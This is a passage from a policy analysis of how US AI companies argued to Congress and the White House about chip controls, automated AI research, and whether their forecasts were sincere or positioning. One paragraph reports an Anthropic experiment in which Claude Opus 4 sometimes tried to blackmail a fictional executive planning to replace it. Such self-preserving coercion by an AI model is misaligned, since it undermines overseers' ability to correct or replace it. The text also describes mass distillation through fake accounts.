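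The request also depended on whether officials could enforce the controls. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion, and Amodei thought it very likely that some had been smuggled. He argued that this did not mean the controls had failed, because smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion. Later evidence is still consistent with his claim, but the sums involved are closer to $10 billion. Mark Beall, who helped to launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now works for the AI Policy Network, told Congress that June of an estimate that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in 2024. Federal prosecutors later charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers.

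### Clark's figures on how much AI speeds up training

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, testified on June 25, 2025, to the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party. An addendum about DeepSeek in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) contains figures directly relevant to whether AI can help build AI.

Anthropic had asked several models to write code that would make another language model train faster. The speed-up is how much faster the training then ran.

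| Who wrote the code | Release | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek R1, updated | May 2025 | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | October 2024 | 26.25% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 200% |
| Experienced human engineer | n/a | 400% |

In a hypothetical 30-day training run, the original R1 would have saved about three hours, its update a little over two days, and Claude Sonnet 3.6 about six days. If "200%" and "400%" mean gains on top of the original speed, Claude Opus 4 would have cut the run to ten days and the engineer to six. Clark did not say whether they do. The smaller percentages make sense only as gains, but people often use "a 200% speed-up" to mean twice as fast, in which case the run would have taken 15 days with Claude Opus 4.

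Anthropic's best reported result rose from a modest improvement with its October Claude model to half the engineer's score with its May model, about seven months later. After such a fast gain, it is unclear how long engineers will keep their advantage.

The test is still narrow. Making a training program more efficient is a well-defined job, and developers can measure success by timing the program. AI research also involves deciding what to try, designing the experiment and working out why it failed, and a model that is good at the first job may be poor at the others. A developer can also remove the same waste from a program only once, so a 200% speed-up on one program is very different from research that moves three times as fast year after year. Clark did not say how large the trained model was, how much room for improvement the original code left, or how long the models or the engineer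 had to work, so an outsider can't tell whether the engineer's figure represents an afternoon's work or a week's.

Anthropic also ran the test itself, on its own models and a competitor's, and kept it private. Clark defended the secrecy by arguing that developers could train for a public test. In the same addendum, he had reported that R1 did better than the newest Claude models on the hardest questions in one evaluation of biological weapons knowledge, which makes it less likely that Anthropic picked only the comparisons it won.

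Clark used the figures to show that DeepSeek trailed American developers. On some of Anthropic's national security tests, he said, each version of R1 was about six months behind the best American models at the time of its release. The lag was longer on the training test, where the updated R1 scored well below a Claude model that was seven months older. He asked for a government office that could run such tests itself. He also wanted tighter chip controls so that the United States could maintain "an enduring advantage," but he did not say that AI would make the advantage last by speeding up research.

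At the House Select Committee on the CCP's hearing *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Representative Nathaniel Moran said he understood that AI systems would soon be able to conduct their own research and development. He asked how the United States could use this ability while keeping Chinese systems from gaining it. Clark called it "a fundamental opportunity and challenge." He said intelligence agencies needed resources to find out whether Chinese models could do AI research, and the government needed to work with American companies to study the risks. As an example of the risks, he described an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 had sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace it, and said nobody would want such a system to design its own successor. Beall called a system that could build its successors the "very clear red line" where the danger starts.

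Neither witness told Moran that whoever automated research first would stay ahead. Clark's answer was mostly about safety, and he said the country would "lose the race" if it neglected safety.

### Anthropic's paper on 2028

The fullest version of the argument from any of the companies is in Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper dated May 14, 2026. *2028* describes two possible outcomes for that year, by which time Anthropic expected transformative AI to have arrived. In one, the United States and its allies hold a large and growing lead. In the other, Chinese developers are only a few months behind.

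The argument is that a developer with more chips can run more experiments and find more improvements in algorithms, which let it get more out of the same chips. Anthropic expected this loop to tighten as AI models did more of the research and helped build their successors. It wrote that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage," which then becomes a durable lead in AI itself. Sixteen months earlier, Amodei had called such a lead a "possibility"; Anthropic now stated it without that qualification.

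Anthropic gave much better evidence for the beginning of this argument than for the end. On the supply of chips, it cited an analysis of company plans in which Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cited an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if officials tightened the controls. Anthropic wrote that developers were increasingly using AI to speed up the development of new models, but it didn't measure how much. Its main evidence of recent progress concerned finding security bugs, a skill that is valuable to attackers and defenders but isn't AI research. The makers of the Firefox browser had fixed more security bugs in one month with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had shared with selected partners, than in all of 2025.

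The size of the predicted lead is also hard to check. Anthropic thought it "may be possible to lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if the United States acted at once, but it did not show how it arrived at that range. It then objected to the word "race," because an ongoing contest has no finish line after which one side has won. That objection is sensible, but it doesn't fit well with the idea of locking in a lead.

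American models became far better at programming between January 2025 and May 2026, but Anthropic's estimates of their lead over Chinese models give little sign that it had begun to compound. In January 2025 Amodei judged that DeepSeek's V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. That June Clark put the lead at about six months. In May 2026 Anthropic put American systems at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones and called such estimates uncertain. The three estimates measure different things, and too little time may have passed for compounding to appear.

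Anthropic attributed the steady gap to Chinese developers getting around the controls by smuggling chips, renting American chips in foreign data centers and training on the outputs of American models. The Financial Times had reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their leading models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. A skeptic could explain the same gap by saying that AI was not yet speeding up research very much, or that good ideas spread quickly whatever governments do. Telling these explanations apart would require closing the loopholes and seeing whether the gap grew.

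Anthropic made three requests, all of them aimed at foreign competition:

- Close the gaps in export controls, including smuggling, the use of foreign data centers, and sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and give enforcement agencies more money.
- Discourage Chinese developers from copying American models, for example through a law stating that this kind of copying is illegal, and make it easier for American companies to share intelligence about it with each other and the government.
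- Continue the Trump administration's effort to promote American AI hardware and models abroad.

It did not ask for federal preemption, changes to copyright or more electricity, although it listed "abundant and cheap energy" among China's strengths.

The paper also includes an argument that does not depend on compounding. Anthropic argued that close competition would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate, whereas a clear lead would leave time for caution even if it lasted only a year or two.

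### OpenAI's letters to Congress

OpenAI wrote to the same House committee on February 12, 2026. The letter's subject was "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI," according to written testimony submitted to the committee that April (Mahmood, 2026). OpenAI's main complaint was that DeepSeek had used distillation on OpenAI's models without permission. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It is common and often legitimate, and developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

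In a document reviewed by Bloomberg, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the abilities of American models and said it had detected new ways of evading its defenses (Taipei Times, 2026). FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on China, adds that DeepSeek employees had reached the models through third-party routers and unauthorized resellers.

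Neither account includes a claim that AI would speed up AI research and so make a lead last. Both concentrate on DeepSeek's conduct, so they are weak evidence about any more general passage in the letter. OpenAI didn't need that argument for this complaint, because a company that spends heavily on a product has reason to object when a competitor copies it, whether or not the product can improve itself.

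A later OpenAI letter is clearer evidence. On May 26, 2026, twelve days after Anthropic published its paper, Chris Lehane wrote to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate, asking them to secure "strategic compute" for the government (Lehane 2026). He meant a dedicated supply of chips, data centers, energy and technicians to run the most advanced models, and he compared it with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency oil stock. He wrote of helping democratic nations "sustain a durable advantage," almost the same phrase as Amodei's.

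Lehane gave different reasons. He wrote that models improve within months while new computing capacity takes much longer to build, so the government could still be preparing for one jump in ability when the next arrived. He credited AI with accelerating scientific discovery and strengthening cyber defense, but did not say it would help build its successors. An official could read the letter as a call to buy computing capacity in advance without believing that AI would improve itself. OpenAI also had a direct interest in the purchase, because the government would use the new capacity to run models like OpenAI's.

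### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two countries do AI research at the same ordinary pace, and one is six months ahead. The leader then reaches a threshold at which its AI systems triple the speed of its research. The follower needs another six months to reach the same threshold. During that time the leader makes 18 months of ordinary progress, so the gap grows from six months of progress to 18.

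The follower's research now runs at triple speed too, so it covers those 18 months of progress in six months. From then on, the gap in ability is three times what it was, but the follower still reaches each point six months after the leader did, as it would have if AI had never sped up research.

The delay grows only if the follower gains a smaller speed-up. The last column of the table gives the delay if a chip shortage limits the follower to 1.5 times its previous speed.

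| Months since the leader reached the threshold | Leader's progress past the threshold, in ordinary months | Gap in progress if both triple their speed | Delay before the follower matches the leader's position, if both triple | Delay if the follower manages only 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 9 | 12 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 6 | 18 | 18 months | 6 months | 12 months |
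| 12 | 36 | 18 months | 6 months | 18 months |

In the last column, the delay grows by one month each month and would reach 24 months, the top of Anthropic's range, after 18 months. That result depends heavily on the assumed speed of the follower's research. If the follower's research ran two and a half times as fast instead of one and a half, the delay after 18 months would still be under ten months.

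Beall made a similar point at the House hearing when he said that what counts is "the relative velocity of each country." Supporters of the lasting-lead argument therefore have to show that AI will speed up the leader's research more than the follower's, and keep doing so.

Anthropic expects a lead in automated AI research to last because automated researchers run on chips, and so do the experiments they design. A country with a tenth of the chips could run fewer of both. Clark's results also suggest that DeepSeek's own models were much less useful for this kind of work than Anthropic's. But a follower could reserve its scarce chips for research and serve fewer customers. It could also buy or steal access to the leader's models and use them as researchers, which Anthropic says Chinese developers already do.

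A six-month delay could matter a great deal even if it never grew. Amodei guessed in his essay that better methods were making training about four times as efficient each year. At that rate, six months of progress halves the computing power needed for the same result, and 18 months cuts it to an eighth. Anthropic warned that a government could take only weeks to start using a new ability to find software weaknesses or guide weapons. If the leader could do something irreversible during the six months when the gap was widest, it would not need the gap to last. But supporters have to defend this claim, about what a country could do with a short lead, separately from the claim that the lead would last.

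### Copying, theft and faster acceleration

Distillation changes the example because it lets the follower gain from the leader's research without repeating it. If the follower needs three months to copy each new model, it stays three months behind however fast the leader moves, because a faster leader also gives it better models to copy.

Chinese developers have tried to copy American models on a large scale. Just Security reported Anthropic's finding that three of them, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had queried Claude more than 16 million times through over 24,000 fake accounts. How much they gained is less certain. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned about foreign copying in a White House memo described by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. He wrote that copied models could appear to match the originals on "select benchmarks" at a fraction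 of the cost. A developer whose copy matched the original only on some tests would be further behind in other areas, perhaps including the skills most important for automating AI research.

Developers can't completely prevent distillation while they sell access to their models. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their models easy to use. If a developer kept its best model private and used it only for research, competitors would have nothing to copy, but the company would lose the revenue that pays for its chips.

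The theft of a model's weights would do more damage, because the thief would get the whole model, including its ability to do research. In the example, the follower would reach the threshold on the day of the theft, and the leader's head start would shrink to whatever progress it made afterward. The thief would still need chips to run many copies of the model, so chip controls limit the harm from a theft. Laboratory security stops a rival from skipping the research and training that would otherwise use up its chips.

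Even a speed-up that kept rising, which people usually imagine when they hear of recursive self-improvement, would not necessarily make the lead permanent. Suppose that the leader's research runs three times as fast for the first six months after the threshold, six times as fast for the next six, and 12 times as fast for the six after that. If the follower goes through the same stages half a year later, the gap in progress grows from 18 months of ordinary research to 36 and then to 72, but the follower still matches each of the leader's achievements six months later. The leader would be vastly more capable at any given moment, so a short window would be correspondingly more dangerous.

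Research might instead get harder as the easy improvements run out. If each country returned to the ordinary pace after making 36 months' worth of progress past the threshold, the gap would shrink back to six months of progress once the follower reached that point. The lead would then have been temporary, as in other technologies.

China also might not be trying to win the contest that the argument describes. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the House committee that Chinese policymakers were aiming to put AI to use rather than to build AGI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). A year earlier, OpenAI had told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Chan was describing the government, and some Chinese companies may still want to build the most capable models. But if the state does not give them the chips and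 money to do so, the United States could keep its research lead without much help from export controls and still lose ground to Chinese factories or armed forces that adopt ordinary AI faster. Anthropic accepted part of this when it wrote that China could make up for less intelligent models by adopting AI more quickly.

### Which requests follow from the argument

The lasting-lead argument is most closely tied to chip controls, since a follower with fewer chips would get a smaller speed-up. The same reasoning covers chipmaking equipment and foreign data centers, where a developer can train on rented chips. Beall pointed out that officials introduced controls in 2022 and took a long time to enforce them, so controls that begin when AI starts to automate research would come too late to do much.

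The need for laboratory security and for measures against distillation follows just as directly from this argument. Anthropic asked for help securing laboratories in its March 2025 filing and for help countering distillation in its 2026 paper.

Electricity is a less certain case. If a lack of power keeps American companies from running all the chips they can buy, new power plants could increase the leader's speed-up. In the example, if American research sped up fourfold and Chinese research threefold, the delay would grow from six months to nine after the leader had made 36 months of progress. But companies would have to use the extra power for research and not just to serve more customers, and power plants take years to build. Clark told Moran that power was the most important thing the United States had to get right, and repeated Anthropic's target of 50 gigawatts by 2027. He based this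 on the industry's general need for computing and did not mention automated research.

Others could use the race to support energy policies that the companies had not requested. Representative Ritchie Torres said at the same hearing that the first country to reach superintelligence would likely become the superpower of the century. He argued against repealing tax credits for clean energy, noting that China had added over 400 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 and the United States a little over 50. Clark agreed that the United States would lose the race without enough energy but declined to choose among energy sources.

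The argument also gives the government a reason to test whether models can do AI research, although that reason has more to do with keeping AI under control than with China. An unreliable system that helps design its successor could pass on its faults, whoever is ahead. Promoting American AI abroad is less closely connected to the argument. Anthropic justified it by the influence that comes from supplying other countries, which would be worth having even if AI never improved itself.

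Federal preemption of state AI laws and broader rights to train on copyrighted work do not follow from the argument as the companies made it. Most state AI laws govern how people use AI, such as rules on deepfakes or on chatbots that act as therapists, and have little effect on how quickly a laboratory improves its next model. A defender could reply that if state laws or copyright suits delayed American developers by three months before the threshold, they would halve a six-month lead. That is possible, but it requires evidence of a delay of about that length, and OpenAI and Google offered none when they asked for both kinds of relief in 2025.

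Clark drew almost the opposite conclusion about state law. While Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI rules, he told the House committee that a federal framework would be best. But he expected extremely powerful systems within about 18 months and thought there was very little time to act. Without a federal law, he said, "we should retain optionality to do something at the State level."

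## The case that the claims were positioning

Many of the companies' requests did not depend on their forecasts. Skeptics see the forecasts as positioning, meaning that the companies talked about powerful AI mainly to get something from the government. This view doesn't require anyone to have lied, since an executive can half-believe a forecast, notice that it helps persuade officials in Washington, and repeat it there with fewer qualifications than he would use among colleagues. The view is strongest when a company wanted a favor before it began citing powerful AI as the reason for it.

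The favors critics have in mind are either help, such as electricity, permits, contracts, purchase guarantees and relief from state law, or regulation that a company can bear more easily than its rivals can. A company seeking help has to persuade officials that AI is valuable and the country needs it quickly, while one seeking regulation has to persuade them that AI is dangerous. Critics have mostly accused OpenAI and Meta of seeking help and Anthropic of seeking regulation, and evidence for one accusation does little to support the other.

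### What OpenAI wanted before DeepSeek

Within days of the March 2025 deadline, Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, accused the companies of seeking help. He wrote that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they "had been lobbying for before anyone had heard of" the Chinese company. Newton may have an interest in the copyright dispute, as he disclosed, because he co-hosts a podcast at the New York Times, which is suing OpenAI and Microsoft.

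His claim can be checked against OpenAI's earlier proposals. When it announced its filing, OpenAI (2025) said its proposals came from its Economic Blueprint, except those on copyright, which updated it. The Blueprint, formally titled *AI in America* (2025), came out on January 13, a week before DeepSeek released R1, and mentions neither DeepSeek nor AGI. The table compares the requests in the two documents.

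| Subject | Blueprint, January 13 | Filing, March 13 |
|---|---|---|
| State law | Preemption for companies that join a voluntary testing program | The same exchange, with broader protection from liability |
| Training data | Assurance that models can learn from publicly available information | Fair use, defended as a matter of national security |
| Permits | AI Economic Zones | The same zones, with possible exclusions from environmental review |
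| Transmission | More federal spending and a National AI Infrastructure Highway | A National Transmission Highway Act, which also covers gas pipelines |
| Public money | Purchase commitments and credit support | The same, with tax credits, loans and a sovereign wealth fund |
| Public universities | AI companies must supply computing power | The same |
| Government records | Digitize them for developers to use | The same |
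| Exports | Share models with allies and limit them for adversaries | More countries in Tier I, no country caps, coordinated bans on Huawei's chips |
| Federal purchasing | Quicker adoption, with few details | Faster security approval; custom models trained on classified data |
| Power equipment | None | Priority orders under the Defense Production Act |
| Child safety and labels on AI-made content | Steps for AI companies to take | None |

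Newton was right about most of the list. OpenAI had already asked for preemption, access to training data, faster permits, new transmission lines and federal financial support before R1 appeared. Its main additions after that concerned exports, federal purchasing and power equipment. The Biden administration announced the diffusion rule on the day the Blueprint came out, so OpenAI had little chance to comment on it in January.

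OpenAI, however, was already citing China as a reason for its proposals in January. It called AI "a race America can and must win," and warned that $175 billion in global funds would flow to Chinese-backed projects if the United States did not attract the money. In March it repeated the warning with "hundreds of billions." On copyright, it complained in January that developers in other countries made no effort to respect the owners of creative work, and that the same material would end up training AI for the benefit of other economies. In March it said the race would be "effectively over" without fair use. DeepSeek gave OpenAI a vivid example for an argument it was already making, and OpenAI then described the consequences of losing as more serious.

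The changes also suit the government that took office between the two documents. OpenAI added gas pipelines, credited some of its financing ideas to the Trump administration, and proposed building on the "Opportunity Zones" of Trump's first term. It dropped the Blueprint's passage on states as "laboratories for democracy" and its section on child safety and labeling AI-made content. The child safety and labeling measures would have required some effort from AI companies, and the filing's only comparable burden was the computing power for universities. Officials had not asked about child safety, which may be why OpenAI left it out.

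OpenAI also added the term AGI. In January it had described the future in softer terms, as an "Intelligence Age" in which children would do things their parents could not. In March it told the White House that people needed the freedom to "access and benefit from AGI." Its public announcement, published the same day, contains almost the same sentence, but with "AI as it advances" in place of "AGI." A company that put forecasts in front of officials to win favors would make this kind of change. But an editor may have been avoiding jargon, and OpenAI was not hiding the idea from the public. A week before the Blueprint, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written on his blog that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI.

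Stable requests are weaker evidence of positioning than they seem. A company that needed electricity in January still needed it in March, and a company that had expected AGI all along would have asked for the same power lines. Stronger evidence would be a request that stayed the same after a new fact should have reduced it. The low reported cost of DeepSeek's R1 may have been such a fact, but OpenAI cited R1 only as a reason to hurry. OpenAI's point that lower prices lead to more use is a partial reason not to ask for less, but it did not consider whether the new methods changed how much the government should build or guarantee.

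The Blueprint also can't show what OpenAI would have asked of a different government, because it appeared in the last week of Biden's term, when everyone knew who would take office next (Nover, 2025). Reporters and advocates already saw it as a sales effort. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI advocates for more funding and ‘AI economic zones’ to drive innovation* (2025) suggested that OpenAI was trying to create a sense of urgency about funding. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, wrote that OpenAI conceded "very little" in return for total preemption of state safety rules. ARI also thought many of the ideas deserved consideration, though none was especially new.

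Newton's point about Meta also holds up. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had defended open models in a July 2024 essay, arguing that closing them would not keep China from getting them. In its filing, Meta named DeepSeek as the competitor that would benefit from export controls on open models. Newton noted that Meta did not mention that researchers had used its Llama models to build applications for the Chinese military. That omission is better evidence of positioning than the age of the request, because it shows that Meta was selective in bringing up China.

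Anthropic also cited DeepSeek, and its main request also predated R1. Amodei had called for tighter chip controls in the Wall Street Journal in early January 2025, with Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser. Newton treated Anthropic more gently than OpenAI and Meta, which he thought were disguising their commercial interests. He compared Anthropic to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter, because it presented its worries about dangerous AI in the language of national security. Seven months later, the administration's AI adviser accused Anthropic of having a commercial motive too.

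### The regulatory-capture charge against Anthropic

The dispute began with a speech that Anthropic's Jack Clark gave at a conference in Berkeley, California. In the published version, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), he compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but Clark said that humanity finds "true creatures," powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands.

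Clark was afraid partly because he could see a path to AI systems designing their successors. He thought AI now improved parts of its successors, with growing independence, though he did not claim that it was already improving itself. He said AI had sped up programmers only marginally a couple of years earlier and had been useless for AI development a couple of years before that. Anthropic had left this claim out of its March filing, and Clark was now making it in public, to an audience that mostly worked on AI.

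David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, responded on X on October 14, 2025, that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem."

Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026, after he had left the White House. In the alleged scheme, as Kahn (2026) explained it in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Anthropic frightens the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which then drive out startups and developers of open models. This could work even if Anthropic did not believe its own warnings.

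Clark's speech seems to give Sacks mixed support. Clark predicted that there would "surely be some crisis," and said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things." But the rules he asked for were mild. He wanted the public to force AI companies to share economic data, monitor their products' effects on mental health and children, and publish details about AI systems that don't behave as intended. Disclosure of this kind costs a company with a large policy staff very little, which fits the capture theory, but it is far from the strict regime that would be needed to drive out competitors.

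Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. A week after Sacks's post, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) gave the full reply, with several arguments that bear on the charge.

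His main evidence was SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. It exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, a provision Amodei said Anthropic had supported and proposed in an early form. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, so the law applied to it but not to small startups. Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation is also hard to reconcile with the hundreds of state AI bills already introduced by March 2025, many of which had little to do with Anthropic's concerns.

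Amodei also argued that Anthropic had no reason to damage startups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers. This answer is weaker, because a company could want many startups to build apps on its models and still want few to train competing models that take its business.

The exemption does not rule out every version of the charge either. Anthropic had published a written safety policy in 2023, so a law requiring such policies would cost it less than it would cost a large rival that had none. A rule can therefore favor Anthropic over other big companies even if it exempts small ones. The size of that advantage depends on the cost of writing and publishing a protocol, which is trivial compared with the cost of training a leading model, so a competitor able to spend billions on chips would not leave the market over it.

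Amodei also argued that Anthropic had given up "significant short-term revenue" by ending sales to companies controlled from China, a step he said no other frontier developer had taken. He gave no figure. If no competitor had followed, the policy cost Anthropic money without raising its rivals' costs. It could still have won Anthropic goodwill among members of Congress who wanted a hard line on China.

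The same statement gives some support to the accusation that Anthropic wanted help. Amodei listed a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War, an offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1, and the company's praise for Trump's AI Action Plan. He also answered complaints that Claude was politically biased, which 404 Media's headline described as Anthropic promising the administration that its AI was not "woke." Anthropic was plainly courting the government. But Amodei also defended the company's support for state regulation, which it would have had good reason to drop if it cared most about contracts.

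### The August 2026 exchange

The argument returned in August 2026 after Gavin Baker, an investor, appeared on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world." Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense." Baker's account was secondhand and nobody produced a recording, so it is poor evidence of what Amodei thinks.

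Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had favored exempted companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or applied only to the most advanced models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the cost of computing. This is a good argument against the capture theory, because if the price of chips already keeps small companies from building leading models, Anthropic gains little by adding paperwork. It would gain more from restrictions on open models, which competitors can run without paying to train them, but Amodei said he wanted rules that left room for such models while addressing their risks.

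Sacks answered that an AI regulator would be like a DMV, the state office where Americans wait in line for a driver's license. He predicted long queues of models awaiting approval and a disadvantage against China, which would not adopt the same limits. Kahn thought this was a false choice. He noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, although large chains find it easier to comply. He also noted that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labeling AI-generated content. Still, an approval queue would be a heavier burden than a kitchen inspection, and a revenue exemption would not shorten the queue for companies that still needed approval.

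Baker's other complaint undermines Sacks's. Baker argued that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and encouraged opposition to data centers around the country. If so, the warnings might have helped Anthropic get regulation, but they also made it much harder to build some of the infrastructure it had asked the government to help with, including 50 gigawatts of new power. Amodei denied that his warnings were the main cause of public hostility, which he blamed on a lack of trust and the industry's failure to deliver on its promises.

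### Other critics and their interests

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had made a similar accusation against Amodei four months before Sacks did. At a press briefing in Paris, he said Amodei believed "AI is so scary that only they should do it" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario*). Huang thought that anyone who wanted safe AI should develop it in the open. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that he had called for a national transparency standard that would also bind his own company. In an interview, Amodei called the claim that he wanted to control the industry an "outrageous lie" (Fortune, 2025).

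Huang later widened the accusation to anyone who asks for regulation. Slashdot quoted him from a January 2026 podcast as saying that the intentions of chief executives who do so were "clearly deeply conflicted" because they were speaking for their own companies. *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he suggested the laboratories' alarm about AI and cyberattacks was also a sales pitch. This charge is slightly different, since a dangerously good hacking model would impress customers and investors as well as officials.

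The Nvidia chief executive's best argument took the warnings at face value. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* reported his view that if the laboratories really could not contain their experiments, the government should close them, and that any chief executive who thought a product unsafe was free not to release it. On this view, a company that keeps building while it asks for rules does not believe its own warnings. The laboratories answer that they need outside help to slow down together. That answer could be sincere, since a company that stopped alone might lose the lead to a less careful one, but a company with no intention of stopping would give the same answer.

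Nvidia has as much at stake as the companies Huang criticizes. Anthropic had asked for export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, so Nvidia would lose money if the government believed Amodei. Huang made his Paris remarks while announcing deals to build data centers across Europe. Nvidia now owns Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, so it profits from the openness he recommends. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that Huang was "doubtless talking his agenda and book," meaning that he argues for whatever benefits his own investments.

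Yann LeCun, then still Meta's chief AI scientist, made the accusation in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to carry out much of a cyberattack. He wrote on X that people seeking regulatory capture were using doubtful studies to scare the public into regulating open models out of existence. Both LeCun and Sacks had possible interests of their own. Meta was then the best-known American developer of open models. Sacks was a venture capitalist before he joined the White House, and investors in startups generally prefer fewer rules.

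The critics could still be right. But Huang's principle that an interested party's arguments are suspect applies to nearly everyone in the debate, including him, since Nvidia gains from the absence of regulation. The accusation depends on whether the proposed rules would protect Anthropic, and the critics have said much less about that than about the company's motives.

### Lobbying and campaign money

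In lobbying disclosures required by federal law, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. OpenAI's steepest increase came under Biden, before DeepSeek drew wide attention and before the Action Plan. Anthropic's came in 2025, the year it told the White House that powerful AI would arrive during Trump's term.

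These sums show that both companies wanted influence, which nobody disputes. They are also tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic's 2025 lobbying came to about 0.04% of its annualized revenue that October. At that price, a company would hire lobbyists whether it feared AI, wanted contracts or both.

The campaign money is much larger and is better evidence of what each side wants. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave his own money. It wants one national set of AI rules in place of differing state laws, which OpenAI had also requested in the Blueprint and its filing. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First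 Action, a group led by two former members of Congress. The group supports AI safeguards and export controls on chips, and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something stronger.

Brockman's donations fit the view that people at OpenAI wanted relief from regulation, though they were personal and don't establish the company's motives. Anthropic's gift was more than six times what it spent on lobbying the previous year, and it went to a cause that Sacks had attacked. It would have been a poor way to win help from the Trump administration. The gift makes more sense if Anthropic wanted the rules themselves, either because it believed its warnings or because it expected the rules to hurt its rivals more.

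### What to expect if the claims were positioning

If the companies made these claims to win favors, we would expect them to have made the claims most strongly to the people who could grant those favors. They would have said less about AGI, or qualified it more, when addressing investors, employees and ordinary customers. The claim that AI will automate AI research fits this pattern badly, since Anthropic's leaders made it in essays and speeches but not in the company's filing. The claim that AGI is near fits better, at least for OpenAI.

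If the claims were positioning, companies' requests should also stay the same while their reasons change, as most of OpenAI's requests did between January and March. But a company with steady needs would show the same pattern. Stronger evidence would be a company that kept asking for a policy after its stated reason had disappeared. If relations with China improved and OpenAI still wanted the same copyright policy, it would have to find a new argument or admit that it had always wanted the policy for ordinary commercial reasons.

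A company that is only positioning should not ask for anything that would hurt it more than help it. But critics who treat requests for help as greed and requests for regulation as an attempt at regulatory capture leave the company nothing to ask for that would count in its favor. To be fair, they have to say in advance what would change their minds. A reasonable standard is support for a rule that would burden the company at least as much as its main rivals. SB 53 comes close, though Anthropic's existing safety policy made it cheaper for Anthropic to follow.

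If the claims were positioning, they should fade once a company has what it wanted or once they become a liability. Sacks's attack made Anthropic's warnings a liability with the White House, and a company interested only in favor would have stopped making them. Amodei's statement a week later did not repeat Clark's point about AI improving the next AI, but this is weak evidence of a retreat because the statement was a short defense of the company's policy positions. Anthropic made the argument at length in its *2028* paper the following May.

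A company that doubted its own forecast would probably spend little preparing for it. Spending on data centers is ambiguous evidence of what a company believes, because a developer needs them to serve paying customers even if AI never reaches the level of a Nobel winner. A company shows its belief much more clearly when it spends on things that would pay off only if the forecast came true, such as automating its own research or guarding against what an automated researcher might do.

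## The case that the companies meant what they forecast

The companies say their filings were advice. If a developer really expects AI at the level of a Nobel Prize winner within two years, officials would have to issue permits now, because power plants and transmission lines take longer than that to build. A government that wants to test such models needs specialists and classified computers before the models exist, and laboratories need protection from foreign spies before they hold anything that valuable. The developer would profit from some of these measures, but they could still be necessary. Staying silent to avoid looking self-interested would leave officials unprepared.

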